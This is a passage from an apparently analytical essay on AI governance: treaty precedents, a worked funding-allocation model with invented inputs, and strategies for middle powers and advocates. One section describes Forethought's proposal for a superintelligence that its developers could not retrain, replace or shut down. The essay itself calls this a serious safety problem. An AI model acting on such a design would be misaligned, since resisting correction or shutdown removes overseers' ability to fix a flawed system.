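The treaty also only partly supports the compliance argument. India took part in the negotiations but still refused to join, because it thought it unfair that five states could keep their weapons. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Many other members had practical reasons to comply, including access to civilian nuclear technology and the assurance that their neighbours would face inspections too.

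The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an imperfect guide to the order of agreement on AI, because it mainly restrained states without nuclear weapons, whereas a US-China agreement would first restrain the two countries' own companies. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a closer precedent. It limited the missile defences of the United States and the Soviet Union, and needed no other members. If the frontier states later wanted to stop others from building dangerous AI, they would probably have to offer something in return, such as access to guarded models for cyber defence.

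The other difference is speed. The treaty took effect more than eight years after the General Assembly's resolution, while AI capabilities now reach followers within months. If Washington and Beijing agreed on limits before recruiting other states, companies elsewhere could pass those limits before those states joined. The two governments could still negotiate first, but they would need to consult the most likely followers while the text could still change.

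### Which tasks need which states

The right number of states depends on the task, and so does the moment when more of them have to join.

| Task | States needed at the start | When more states become necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring unreleased models | The developer's own government | When developers can train frontier models elsewhere |
| Limiting frontier training | The United States, China and the main chip suppliers | Before the limit takes effect and developers look for other data centres |
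| Warning others of AI incidents | Any two governments | Now, because agents have already broken into systems abroad |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | A few states with skilled institutes | While the institutes design the tests, to cover more languages and local systems |
| Limiting the release of dangerous model weights | The United States and China | Before companies elsewhere can train such models |
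| Screening DNA orders | States where companies make DNA to order | Before refused customers turn to suppliers elsewhere |

Wide membership is easiest to achieve for incident warnings. A small country needs only a staffed contact point to take part, and its participation doesn't weaken anyone else's rules. Wide membership is much harder to achieve for a limit on frontier training, because the states that matter most are those with large data centres, and each could profit by staying out and offering companies a place to train. Negotiators would need commitments from those states before announcing the limit.

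A small group would be enough for some tasks under the coverage argument alone, but not under the consent argument. A decision to build AI that far exceeds human abilities could affect everyone permanently, and countries left out of it might have no later chance to object. By contrast, a small group can adopt most safety rules, let others comment, and revise them a year later. A funder who values consent should therefore put wide consultation ahead of speed for decisions that nobody could reverse. A temporary pause would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead, but it could also harm people who had no say, such as patients waiting for a treatment that AI might help to find.

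## Turn the estimates into a budget

A funder who has estimated reach, ease and payoff delay for each place can combine them in a short calculation. The example below covers four programmes: policy work in the United States, engagement with China, efforts to influence developers through other jurisdictions, and resilience in recipient states. All the inputs are invented, so a funder using the method would need to replace them with its own estimates.

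### The model and its inputs

Each programme gets a score, *k*:

*k* = reach × ease × probability of being ready in time

Ease is tractability relative to American policy work, which is set at 1. Doubling spending on a programme with an ease of 2 removes twice as large a fraction of the risk it can reach as doubling spending on American policy work would. The probabilities come from the readiness formula used earlier for the follower lag, with a median wait of three years before the decisive event.

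| Programme | Reach over misalignment | Reach over misuse | Ease | Payoff delay | Probability of being ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 year | 0.8 |
| Engagement with China | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1 | 3 years | 0.5 |
| Leverage through other jurisdictions | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 4 years | 0.4 |
| Resilience in recipient states | 0.02 | 0.40 | 2 | 3 years | 0.5 |

The reaches overlap and need not add up to 1. For example, American and European law can both affect how OpenAI tests a model.

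Suppose each doubling of a programme's spending adds the same benefit, in proportion to *k*. As in the earlier example with two places, the next dollar then does the most good where *k* divided by present spending is highest, and the best split is in proportion to *k*:

best share for a programme = its *k* ÷ the sum of all four *k*s

If a funder gives misalignment 80 per cent of the weight and misuse 20 per cent, US policy has a weighted reach of 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.56 and a *k* of 0.56 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.448.

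| Programme | Weighted reach | Ease × readiness | *k* | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy | 0.56 | 1 × 0.8 | 0.448 | 57% |
| China | 0.26 | 1 × 0.5 | 0.130 | 17% |
| Leverage | 0.28 | 1 × 0.4 | 0.112 | 14% |
| Resilience | 0.096 | 2 × 0.5 | 0.096 | 12% |
| Sum | | | 0.786 | |

The table below changes one assumption at a time. In the first pair of columns, misalignment has 30 per cent of the weight and misuse has 70. The second pair returns to weights of 80 and 20 but cuts the median wait to 1.3 years, which lowers the probabilities of being ready to about 0.6, 0.2, 0.12 and 0.2.

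| Programme | *k*, more weight on misuse | Best share | *k*, shorter wait | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US policy | 0.46 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.368 | 41% | 0.56 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.336 | 73% |
| China | 0.285 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.143 | 16% | 0.26 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.052 | 11% |
| Leverage | 0.23 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.092 | 10% | 0.28 × 1 × 0.12 = 0.034 | 7% |
| Resilience | 0.286 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.286 | 32% | 0.096 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.038 | 8% |

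The weights matter most for resilience, whose share rises from 12 to 32 per cent when misuse gets more weight. China's share hardly changes, because its reach over the two risks is similar.

US policy's share rises to 73 per cent under a shorter wait entirely because its delay is only one year. If the American programme were a bill that took three years to have an effect, its probability of being ready would be 0.2, like China's, and its share would be 47 per cent. A funder who expects the decisive event soon should therefore estimate the delay of the specific American proposal rather than of American work in general.

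### Why the largest share and the next dollar can go to different places

Suppose the world now spends $100 million a year on these programmes, with 80 per cent going to US policy, 8 to China, 10 to leverage and 2 to resilience. This split is invented too, since nobody has a reliable count. With weights of 80 and 20 and the three-year wait, the next dollar compares as follows:

| Programme | *k* ÷ present spending | Value of the next dollar, with US policy as 1 |
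|---|---|---|
| US policy | 0.448 ÷ 80 = 0.0056 | 1 |
| China | 0.130 ÷ 8 = 0.0163 | 2.9 |
| Leverage | 0.112 ÷ 10 = 0.0112 | 2.0 |
| Resilience | 0.096 ÷ 2 = 0.0480 | 8.6 |

The United States should still get the largest share, because doubling the work there does more than four times as much good as doubling resilience work. But doubling American work costs $80 million, while doubling resilience work costs $2 million. The United States already receives more than the 57 per cent it merits, and resilience work receives a sixth of the 12 per cent it merits, so the next dollar should go to resilience work, as it should in the other two cases.

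New money would go only to resilience until spending there reached about $6 million, when China would become an equally good place for the next dollar. If funders kept following the rule, they would put about $15 million of the first $40 million into resilience, $15 million into China and $10 million into leverage. US policy would deserve more only after that. Total spending would by then match the best split, without anyone having cut an American grant.

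The result depends heavily on the $2 million spending estimate, which may leave out what ministries, banks and hospitals spend on the same defences. If total spending on this work is actually above $17 million, the next dollar does more good in American policy than in resilience. The ease of resilience work could fall from 2 to 0.7 before China overtook it, so checking how much others spend is more useful than refining the estimate of ease.

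*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses a similar model to compare preparing for AI that arrives within 20 years with preparing for AI that arrives later. It divides by all the resources a problem will receive before somebody needs the solution, not only by what it receives now. A funder applying this model should therefore add grants that others are likely to make soon, such as the OpenAI Foundation's planned spending on resilience, to current spending.

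Cotton-Barratt's results also show how fragile such models are. Using the median guesses of a few colleagues, Cotton-Barratt found that work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on later arrival. In a second version, where today's work attracts more work in future, work on later arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. Replacing one colleague's guesses with another's could also reverse the result. A funder can check for this fragility by asking several people to fill in the input table separately, before they discuss it, and seeing whether they would all fund the same programme next.

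### Does each doubling really add the same benefit?

The assumption is most natural when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If a solution is as likely to cost between $1 million and $2 million as between $2 million and $4 million, or between $4 million and $8 million, each doubling of the budget adds the same amount to the chance of success. In a separate essay, Cotton-Barratt extends the reasoning to fields with many different problems, such as lobbying for a range of related policy changes. One piece of evidence is that new drug approvals in the United States have followed a roughly straight line over time while the resources behind them grew exponentially.

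Drug research resembles AI governance only loosely, and the theory has critics. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an essay about how to spend thinking time, argues that the explanation that people pick the low-hanging fruit first largely assumes its conclusion. That explanation holds only if some opportunities are many times better than others and people can tell which.

Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than this in a new field and lower in an exhausted one. The essay cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found that the number of leading contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors in young fields, and with its logarithm in mature ones. Counting contributors may be a poor measure of progress, but AI governance is young enough for the square root to be worth trying.

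If benefits grow with the square root of spending, the best shares are proportional to *k* squared. The same *k*s then give 84 per cent to US policy, 7 to China, 5 to leverage and 4 to resilience, which is close to the assumed present split. The next dollar still does the most good in resilience, but only about 1.4 times as much as in US policy, rather than 8.6 times. Because *k* no longer measures the benefit of a doubling, this is a stress test and not a second estimate. Much of the case for moving money out of US policy therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A funder who relies on that case should look for direct evidence of the shape, such as whether last year's weakest American grants were much worse than the best.

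### Hedging across views

A funder who thinks the two sets of weights are equally likely to be right should average each programme's *k* across the two, which gives budget shares of 49, 16, 12 and 23 per cent. Choosing one set when the other is right would do as much damage as losing 11 to 13 per cent of the total budget. The averaged split reduces that loss to 2 to 4 per cent, whichever set is right.

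Hedging loses little because of diminishing returns. The averaged split takes from each programme the money that would have done the least good there. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* makes this argument for dividing a large budget among several worldviews, meaning sets of beliefs about what is good and how to achieve it. It adds that working in several areas makes it easier to expand whichever one later looks best. But it accepts that smaller donors may do better to concentrate, and that philanthropists can take more risk than investors because bankruptcy is not the same danger for them. Someone with $500,000 usually can't give any of the four programmes enough to lower its returns much, so they should put the whole sum where the next dollar does the most good.

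Averaging works here because both sets of weights measure expected harm. But Coefficient Giving argues that some moral views have no common scale. A funder might care about preventing deaths and also, for its own sake, about giving small states a say in decisions that could affect them forever. No experiment could establish how many lives having that say is worth. In such cases, Coefficient Giving divides money according to how credible it finds each view overall, and accepts that this won't maximise good by any single measure.

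Giving each view a fixed budget can also prevent trades that would benefit both, as Sempere (2023) points out in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*. Suppose a funder reserves $5 million a year for preventing deaths and $5 million for giving small states a say. In 2027, another $1 million would achieve four units of good in the deaths budget and one in the other. In 2028, after the available projects change, it would achieve one and four. Moving $1 million from the small-states budget to the deaths budget in 2027, and $1 million back in 2028, would leave each view three units better off by its own standard.

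Trading between the two budgets would capture that gain, but Sempere suspects that the exchange rate would depend on who negotiates best. He would prefer funders to estimate the relative value of different kinds of work directly. He admits that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative long-term risks, and he works for an organisation that develops them. Until they improve, a reasonable compromise is to allow loans between the budgets, repaid within a few years.

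The budget also needs to hedge against uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for it within the next few years, while its other teams spread their work across several possible timelines. The advantage over having everyone plan for an average date is that the team planning for short timelines can choose projects that would make no sense if there were a decade left.

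### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that the programmes don't affect each other, but Leicht claims that leverage work harms safety advocates in Washington. If doubling leverage work undid a tenth of what doubling American work achieves, the *k* for leverage would fall from 0.112 to 0.067 and its best share of the budget from 14 to 9 per cent. If it undid an eighth, the next dollar for leverage would do no more good than one for US policy, and if it undid a quarter, leverage work would do no net good.

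Before subtracting any harm, a funder needs someone to judge whether it is real. The Survival and Flourishing Fund now consults a panel of outside organisations about grants whose balance of good and harm is disputed. According to Manifund, the panel's nine members were asked about 30 to 35 proposed grants and could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, but had no veto. A panel like this could include both people who work in Washington and people who work in Brussels, since the two groups would notice different harms. Programmes can also help each other, as when a country uses a delay won in Washington to prepare.

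The formula also omits the minimum useful size of a project, which matters most where spending is lowest. It assigns an extremely high value to the first dollar in a field with no funding, although one dollar buys nothing there. Suppose 20 countries share the $2 million for resilience equally and a working cyber defence team costs $500,000. Each country has $100,000, too little for a team. Another $2 million spread evenly across all 20 would still produce no teams, but split among five countries it would complete one in each. The next dollar should therefore go to resilience only if enough other money goes to the same country to complete a team.

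Minimum size is also a problem for small funders who divide their own budgets according to the best split for the whole world. Twelve per cent of a $2 million budget is $240,000, which is less than half the cost of a team. If the same funder followed the rule for the next dollar and gave everything to resilience, it could pay for four teams.

Funders may run out of good proposals before they run out of money. In the example, the next $40 million includes $15 million for resilience. If funders can find only $5 million of good resilience proposals, the other $10 million should go to the next best uses. The $40 million would then divide into about $17 million for China, $12 million for leverage, $6 million for US policy and $5 million for resilience. US policy would get new money even though it had the lowest priority.

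A funder should check that such a shortage is real, since a lack of proposals may only reflect whom its staff know. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), an essay for letting more people make grants, argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Someone who has spent ten years in Kenyan hospitals may know which three engineers to hire. Giving that person a small budget costs little compared with the 10 million that resilience would otherwise lose.

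It is harder to account for the chance that programmes will fail together. When two programmes protect against the same harm, the second is worth most when the first fails. If each has an independent 50 per cent chance of preventing a disaster, together they have a 75 per cent chance, so the second adds 25 percentage points. It adds nothing if whatever defeats the first would also defeat the second.

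A hostile US administration could undermine both US policy and leverage by blocking a federal rule and threatening tariffs against any country that tried to impose its own. Halving the *k* for leverage to allow for this would cut leverage's share of the budget from 14 to 8 per cent. Resilience measures such as hospital backups in Jakarta work whoever governs in Washington, but their share would rise only from 12 to 13 per cent because the formula spreads the released money over all the other programmes. A funder who wants more protection against a hostile administration would have to give resilience more than the formula does.

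Programmes can also fail together because they share a donor. If officials came to believe that a funder profited from the policies it promoted, its grantees in several capitals might lose credibility at the same time. As a precaution, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in and donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to Manifund. Using a different donor for each programme would offer more protection, but few donors are large enough.

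### Dates for moving money

The funder should write down in advance which events would change an input, by how much, and when someone will check for them. Otherwise bad news is easy to explain away. The table shows four triggers for the case with weights of 80 and 20. The sizes of the changes are invented, and each row changes only one input.

| Date | What to check | Change if the condition is met | Result |
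|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force's report, due in early February, proposes binding rules for unreleased models | Ease of US policy rises from 1 to 1.5 | Its best share rises from 57 to 67%, but the next dollar still goes to resilience |
| 1 June 2027 | Neither Washington nor Beijing has confirmed that their AI incident channel works | Ease of work with China falls from 1 to 0.5 | Its best share falls from 17 to 9% |
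| 1 November 2027 | Hospitals in funded countries install urgent updates no faster than a year earlier | Ease of resilience falls from 2 to 0.5 | Its best share falls from 12 to 3%, and the next dollar goes to China |
| 1 December 2027 | Neither the EU nor Australia has made a developer accept a demand that it resisted | Ease of leverage falls from 1 to 0.5 | The next dollar there does no more good than in US policy |

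Some events, such as a large grant from another funder or a much shorter follower lag, should prompt an immediate review. In the example, an extra $15 million from another funder for resilience would eliminate its advantage over US policy.

A trigger is useful only if the funder can move money when it goes off. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round closed to applicants on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, so a funder that relied on a similar process could wait more than five months. Lightcone Commons, a newer platform where several donors fund the same round, hopes to run a round every month.

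Holding a reserve avoids the wait but delays other grants. Coefficient Giving points out that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, used a model to conclude tentatively that funders should together spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. At the time, the AI risk community was spending at most 3 per cent. A reserve for triggers should therefore be small, with a date after which the funder spends it on the best available grants even if no trigger has occurred.

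### Signs that a split follows habit

Companies have the same trouble moving money, and researchers have studied it for longer. McKinsey's *How to put your money where your strategy is* found that most companies give the same business units the same resources year after year, and that those that move resources are worth 40 per cent more on average after 15 years. McKinsey sells strategy advice, so it benefits from that conclusion. *Resource re‐allocation capabilities in internal capital markets* (Lovallo, Brown and colleagues, 2020) also found that firms that moved more money between segments were generally more profitable. Beyond a certain point, more movement went with lower profits, but hardly any firms had reached that point. Both findings are correlations, and profitable firms may simply find it easier to move money.

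An unchanged split is suspicious if the inputs to a funder's budget have changed. A funder that gave 80 per cent to US policy in 2025, and did so again in 2026 after the agent incidents and the shelving of a chip rule, should be able to show why those changes cancelled out.

An even split deserves just as much suspicion. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo argue in *Corporate Capital Allocation* (2011) that managers tend to divide money equally among whatever units are listed. With these inputs, giving each of the four programmes 25 per cent would waste about a fifth of the budget, slightly more than the lopsided present split does. A funder can test for this habit by dividing "resilience" into "cyber defence" and "disease detection" on the budget form. If the two lines together get more than the single line did, the form is influencing the split. The model avoids this effect only if the funder also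 divides the *k* for resilience between the new lines.

The most telling check is to compare actual grants across programmes. Once a year, the funder can take the weakest grant it made in each programme and the strongest one it turned down, remove the programme names where possible, and ask outside reviewers to rank them all. If the best rejected resilience proposal ranks above several funded American grants, resilience is getting too small a share of the budget. The funder can correct this with new money if its budget is growing. If not, it should give the American grantees a final year at reduced funding, because groups that fear losing all their funding at each review will struggle to hire good people.

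## Adjust the split to who is deciding

The best split describes the field's combined effort, and hardly any member should copy it. If 57 per cent of all effort should go to US policy, as in the first case of the budget model, a Canadian adviser should not spend 57 per cent of her week on it. She should work where she has a comparative advantage, which means where she gives up the least by not doing other work.

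For example, suppose a former Senate aide would do 10 units of good a year in Washington and 5 in Ottawa, while a Canadian adviser would do 3 in Washington and 4 in Ottawa. The aide would do more good than the adviser in either city, but together they would achieve the most, 14 units, with the aide in Washington and the adviser in Ottawa. They would achieve 13 if both worked in Washington and only 8 if they swapped cities. The adviser should therefore stay in Ottawa even if she thinks Washington is by far the more important capital.

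These numbers depend on the citizenship, language, legal standing, mandate and reputation of whoever is deciding. Many US government jobs are open only to citizens, and someone who doesn't speak Mandarin can do little in Beijing without help. Australia's parliament can order developers to report incidents, which even the richest American foundation can't do. A charity founded to improve health in Kenya may have no right to spend its money in Washington. A lawyer known for writing strict European rules may get fewer meetings in the US Senate than a newcomer.

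### A funder whose money is foreign almost everywhere

A large funder can get around most of these limits by paying local people, but its money is still foreign. A Nigerian AI safety organiser finds that government officials see existential risk as someone else's problem, but respond immediately to the fear that the value of Nigerian work and data will go to San Francisco while Nigeria gets the disruption. If a Californian foundation paid for a Nigerian campaign about extinction, these officials would find the message unpersuasive and be suspicious of its source.

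Local law can also restrict how funders give. India requires an organisation to register with the government or obtain its permission before accepting foreign money, and since 2020 it has barred recipients from passing that money on to other groups. Koskinen's proposal for Japan, one large grant for a local body to divide up, would therefore not work in India.

Suppose the funder wants to spend $1 million a year on AI advice to Indonesian ministries. It could start a new organisation, which could hire for this work and would have no past positions to defend. But all of the organisation's income would be foreign, and ministers would soon ask who was behind it. Leicht reports that some middle-power safety groups that have turned to national interests work quietly and avoid association with the rest of the field. Secrecy is a poor solution, because the link would do more damage if a newspaper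 uncovered it than if it were announced openly.

An established university with an income of $20 million would get only about 5 per cent of its budget from the same grant, and ministers would already know its professors. Leicht wants funders to repeat what they did in American national security, where they made large grants to leading institutions and brought experienced policy staff together with AI specialists. But the university may take the money, carry on much as before and drop the subject when the grant ends. The funder can reduce that risk by paying for named posts that the university promises to keep.

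The funder should pay nobody in the country if a ministry or local donor would pay anyway, or if foreign money would make good advocates lose their access to government. The funder can check whether access is at risk by asking the applicant's main contacts in government whether they would still take the applicant's advice after a newspaper had named the donor. If they wouldn't, the money can go to things that any country can use. For example, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AI safety non-profits across the world have adopted the evaluation tools that AISI built for itself.

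### What a government owes its own citizens

Voters outside the frontier states judge their governments on jobs, prices and security at home. Some advocates see no conflict between these concerns and preventing a global catastrophe. In testimony on openparliament.ca, one told a Canadian parliamentary committee that stopping superintelligence would not hurt Canada, because no country could control such a system and any country that built one would endanger itself. Leicht replies that even if this is true, nobody has had much success convincing governments of it. A strategy that also benefits citizens sooner is more likely to survive an election.

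Bargaining for access to frontier models is one such strategy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggests that countries host data centres for American developers in return for a promise to sell them the same models the developers sell in the US. He thinks a developer might agree if the country could build about a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years. He would negotiate with companies rather than Washington because deals with Washington can spread to other subjects. In December 2025, he says, American negotiators brought food standards into a technology deal with Britain. A company with large data centres abroad would also have a reason to lobby against export bans.

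When Leicht spoke, no country had obtained such a promise, and it would cover only models on general sale. For restricted models like Mythos, he expects Washington to impose security standards, including on ties to China. As insurance, Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends buying from several suppliers and keeping some less advanced models under national control.

Access deals give hospitals and cyber agencies better tools without creating another frontier developer. They may still raise global risk a little, because extra data centres let existing developers run and possibly train more models.

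Pooling supply-chain strengths relies on threats rather than the offers used in an access deal. guywj adds that a coalition formed for this purpose could later build a frontier model together. Pooling lowers global risk only if the members demand safety measures as well as access.

### The price of a joint frontier model

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a coalition would need about $500 billion over four years to build a model that matches the best American ones.

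| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as cheaper electricity and money for host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up by leaving other developers | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
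| Energy and electricity grids | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to write code in the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht says he is no expert on chips or data centres and could be off by a lot. He told 80,000 Hours that every six months of delay would add at least another $100 billion, as chips became scarcer and Washington became more alert.

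Leicht thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia could start the project. Britain, Japan and South Korea would probably not risk their ties with Washington. The coalition would still depend on American chips, so it would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if Washington blocked chip sales. To stop members from leaving, it would collect most of the money at the start and not refund it. He doesn't expect any of this to happen.

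He also rejects a cheaper project that would stay a few months behind the frontier. If the United States cut off its allies, a second-best model would not replace what they had lost, and if they kept their access, they could buy the best one. An open-weight model that reliably trailed the frontier by four months would also make dangerous abilities available to everyone four months after they first appeared.

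Governments are nevertheless spending on smaller projects. Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports a Canadian investment that is less than half a per cent of Leicht's estimate. The Canadian government wants more control over sensitive data, which a model behind the frontier can provide. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that scattered national projects in the low billions are unlikely to change much when five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. It recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security and control matter more than cost.

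For global risk, the joint model is the most troubling of the four strategies. Suppose there are five frontier developers and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.98^5), and a sixth developer with the same risk raises it to 11.4 per cent. To cancel that increase, the newcomer would have to cut the risk from each of the other five from 2 per cent to 1.6. It might do so if the governments behind it joined an agreement to slow down. But it is more likely to make the other developers hurry, and one more party would have to agree to any pause.

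Leicht's plan would also deliberately spread know-how, because it relies on recruits bringing techniques from American developers. But a government-funded developer would face less pressure to sell products quickly, and the world would depend less on one country's politics. These advantages are real but seem too uncertain to justify the project on safety grounds.

### Testing and mediation

Britain has specialised in testing. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls the British institute, AISI, the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by examining models before release.

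But the institute needs others' permission to test new models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. AISI stated that month that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after weeks of talks with Washington and the companies. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name all the models. Asked whether the access would last, he said that countries relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

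A testing institute is harder to cut off if it works with others. Britain and Canada have agreed to share evaluation methods and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests (The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*). Britain may also use its experience in chip design to develop ways to verify that AI systems follow rules (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The United States and China would need such methods for any limit on training, and neither would readily trust methods developed by the other.

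The demand for shared tests is growing. Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised on 9 November to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

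Singapore is better placed to mediate, since it has working relations with both frontier states. Its minister Tan Kiat How proposed in September that countries agree on evaluation, safeguards, incident reporting and open channels without adopting the same regulations, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). Washington and Beijing now talk directly, so they need a mediator less than they did in 2025, but Singapore could still help when those talks stall. It could also bring in the companies. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists their absence among the weaknesses of the official dialogue.

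Testing and mediation are the least dangerous of the four strategies because they don't create another AI developer and any country can use the results. Weak tests could falsely reassure people, and an institute that fears losing access may soften its findings. Voters may also see little benefit, so it helps to combine testing with protection at home. For example, Narayan could tell his audience that a central monitoring service had cut the time government bodies took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*).

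### Forethought's two-stage plan

Forethought assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that the United States could then dominate every other country. In the first stage of its plan, middle powers keep as much economic and military strength as they can while AI improves rapidly. Their main aim is access to frontier models on equal terms, which they seek by hosting data centres, adopting AI widely, buying shares in the developers and supporting American foreign policy. Forethought advises them against building their own frontier model because catching up looks too hard.

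Access alone might be enough if AI companies capture only a small part of the value that AI creates, and if most of the factories, workers and expertise that turn AI into products remain outside the United States. Both conditions are plausible today, but robots could make the second less likely to hold.

The other stage is a fallback. If the United States still seems headed for total dominance, middle powers ask for a pause and demand that any superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. They have to press for this early, while they still have something to bargain with.

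A refusal would protect nobody if American leaders could switch it off. Forethought therefore accepts that the United States would have to be unable to get around the refusal by retraining, replacing or shutting down the system, and that this might look insane to Americans. It would also be a serious safety problem, because nobody could correct the system if its training had gone wrong in some other way.

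The first stage has dangers too. Forethought suggests that allies might eventually demand the means to destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promises, which could turn a trade dispute into a war. It also concedes that stronger middle powers could intensify races, and that alerting governments to superintelligence could bring it sooner. On the other hand, having several strong democracies would protect the world if one political system failed, and those democracies could press for a slowdown. A government can adopt the early steps on access without committing itself to the later ones.

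### Moving, working remotely or staying

An advocate outside the United States can compare routes by how likely each is to put them near a decision, how much that decision matters, and how much better they would do the job than whoever would otherwise have it. The last factor weakens the case for moving to Washington. Decisions there matter a great deal, but competition for jobs is fierce, and an advocate who is only slightly better than the runner-up adds little. Their home country, meanwhile, may lose its only specialist. Leicht says a "staggeringly high" number of people who want to help their home countries end up in work focused on the United States.

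Remote work on US policy is promising for research but poor for persuasion. Someone in Manila can study how inspectors might verify a limit on AI training, and several governments could use the findings. In 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offered a fellowship that let people work remotely on technical questions of this kind. But a foreigner abroad can't vote in American elections or legally donate to candidates, and will rarely be there in person when congressional staff need a quick answer.

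Advocates working at home usually affect smaller decisions, but they have a much better chance of affecting them. Brazil can't regulate Californian companies, but it could fund public research, or ban frontier development while allowing everyday uses of AI. A country with no frontier developer would give up little by passing such a ban. In a wargame at a recent conference, the European team issued policies that the developers mostly ignored, then proposed a treaty to halt the race to superintelligence, which the American and Chinese teams signed. The organiser found this encouraging but warned that wargames are not reality. A single game shows that such an outcome is imaginable but provides almost no evidence of how likely it is.

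The best work at home also depends on the country. A Canadian who read Leicht's advice to pursue national interests was relieved to find a way to contribute that did not depend on getting a job at an American organisation. Canadian ministers already build AI coalitions, so a Canadian can help shape what those coalitions ask for. British advocates have an opportunity in 2027, when, according to Chatham House, AI will be central to Britain's G20 presidency.

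The Nigerian organiser thinks Leicht's advice suits countries with strong institutions and enough economic weight for others to notice their interests, whereas Nigeria first has to get into the negotiations. The organiser also thinks advocates can pursue national and global aims together, because an official who understands misuse can both protect Nigerians and contribute more at international meetings. This argument is convincing for misuse but less so for misalignment inside an American company, because even a well-trained Nigerian official couldn't inspect the company.

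For most people, working on policy at home or doing research remotely has a higher expected value than moving. Moving is better for someone with a rare skill or a firm offer of a job close to an important decision. The move need not be permanent, and two years at a Californian testing organisation could be excellent preparation for running a national institute in Jakarta.

| Who is deciding | Where to start | When to do something else |
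|---|---|---|
| Large funder | Strong proposals in several states, from institutions with other income | If foreign money would cost local advocates their access, pay for shared tools instead |
| Non-frontier government | Protection at home, access deals, and testing or mediation if it has the skills and trust | Reconsider a joint frontier model only if Washington cuts off its allies and partners commit money they can't withdraw |
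| Advocate outside the United States | Policy at home or remote technical research | Move for a particular job that the next candidate would do much worse |
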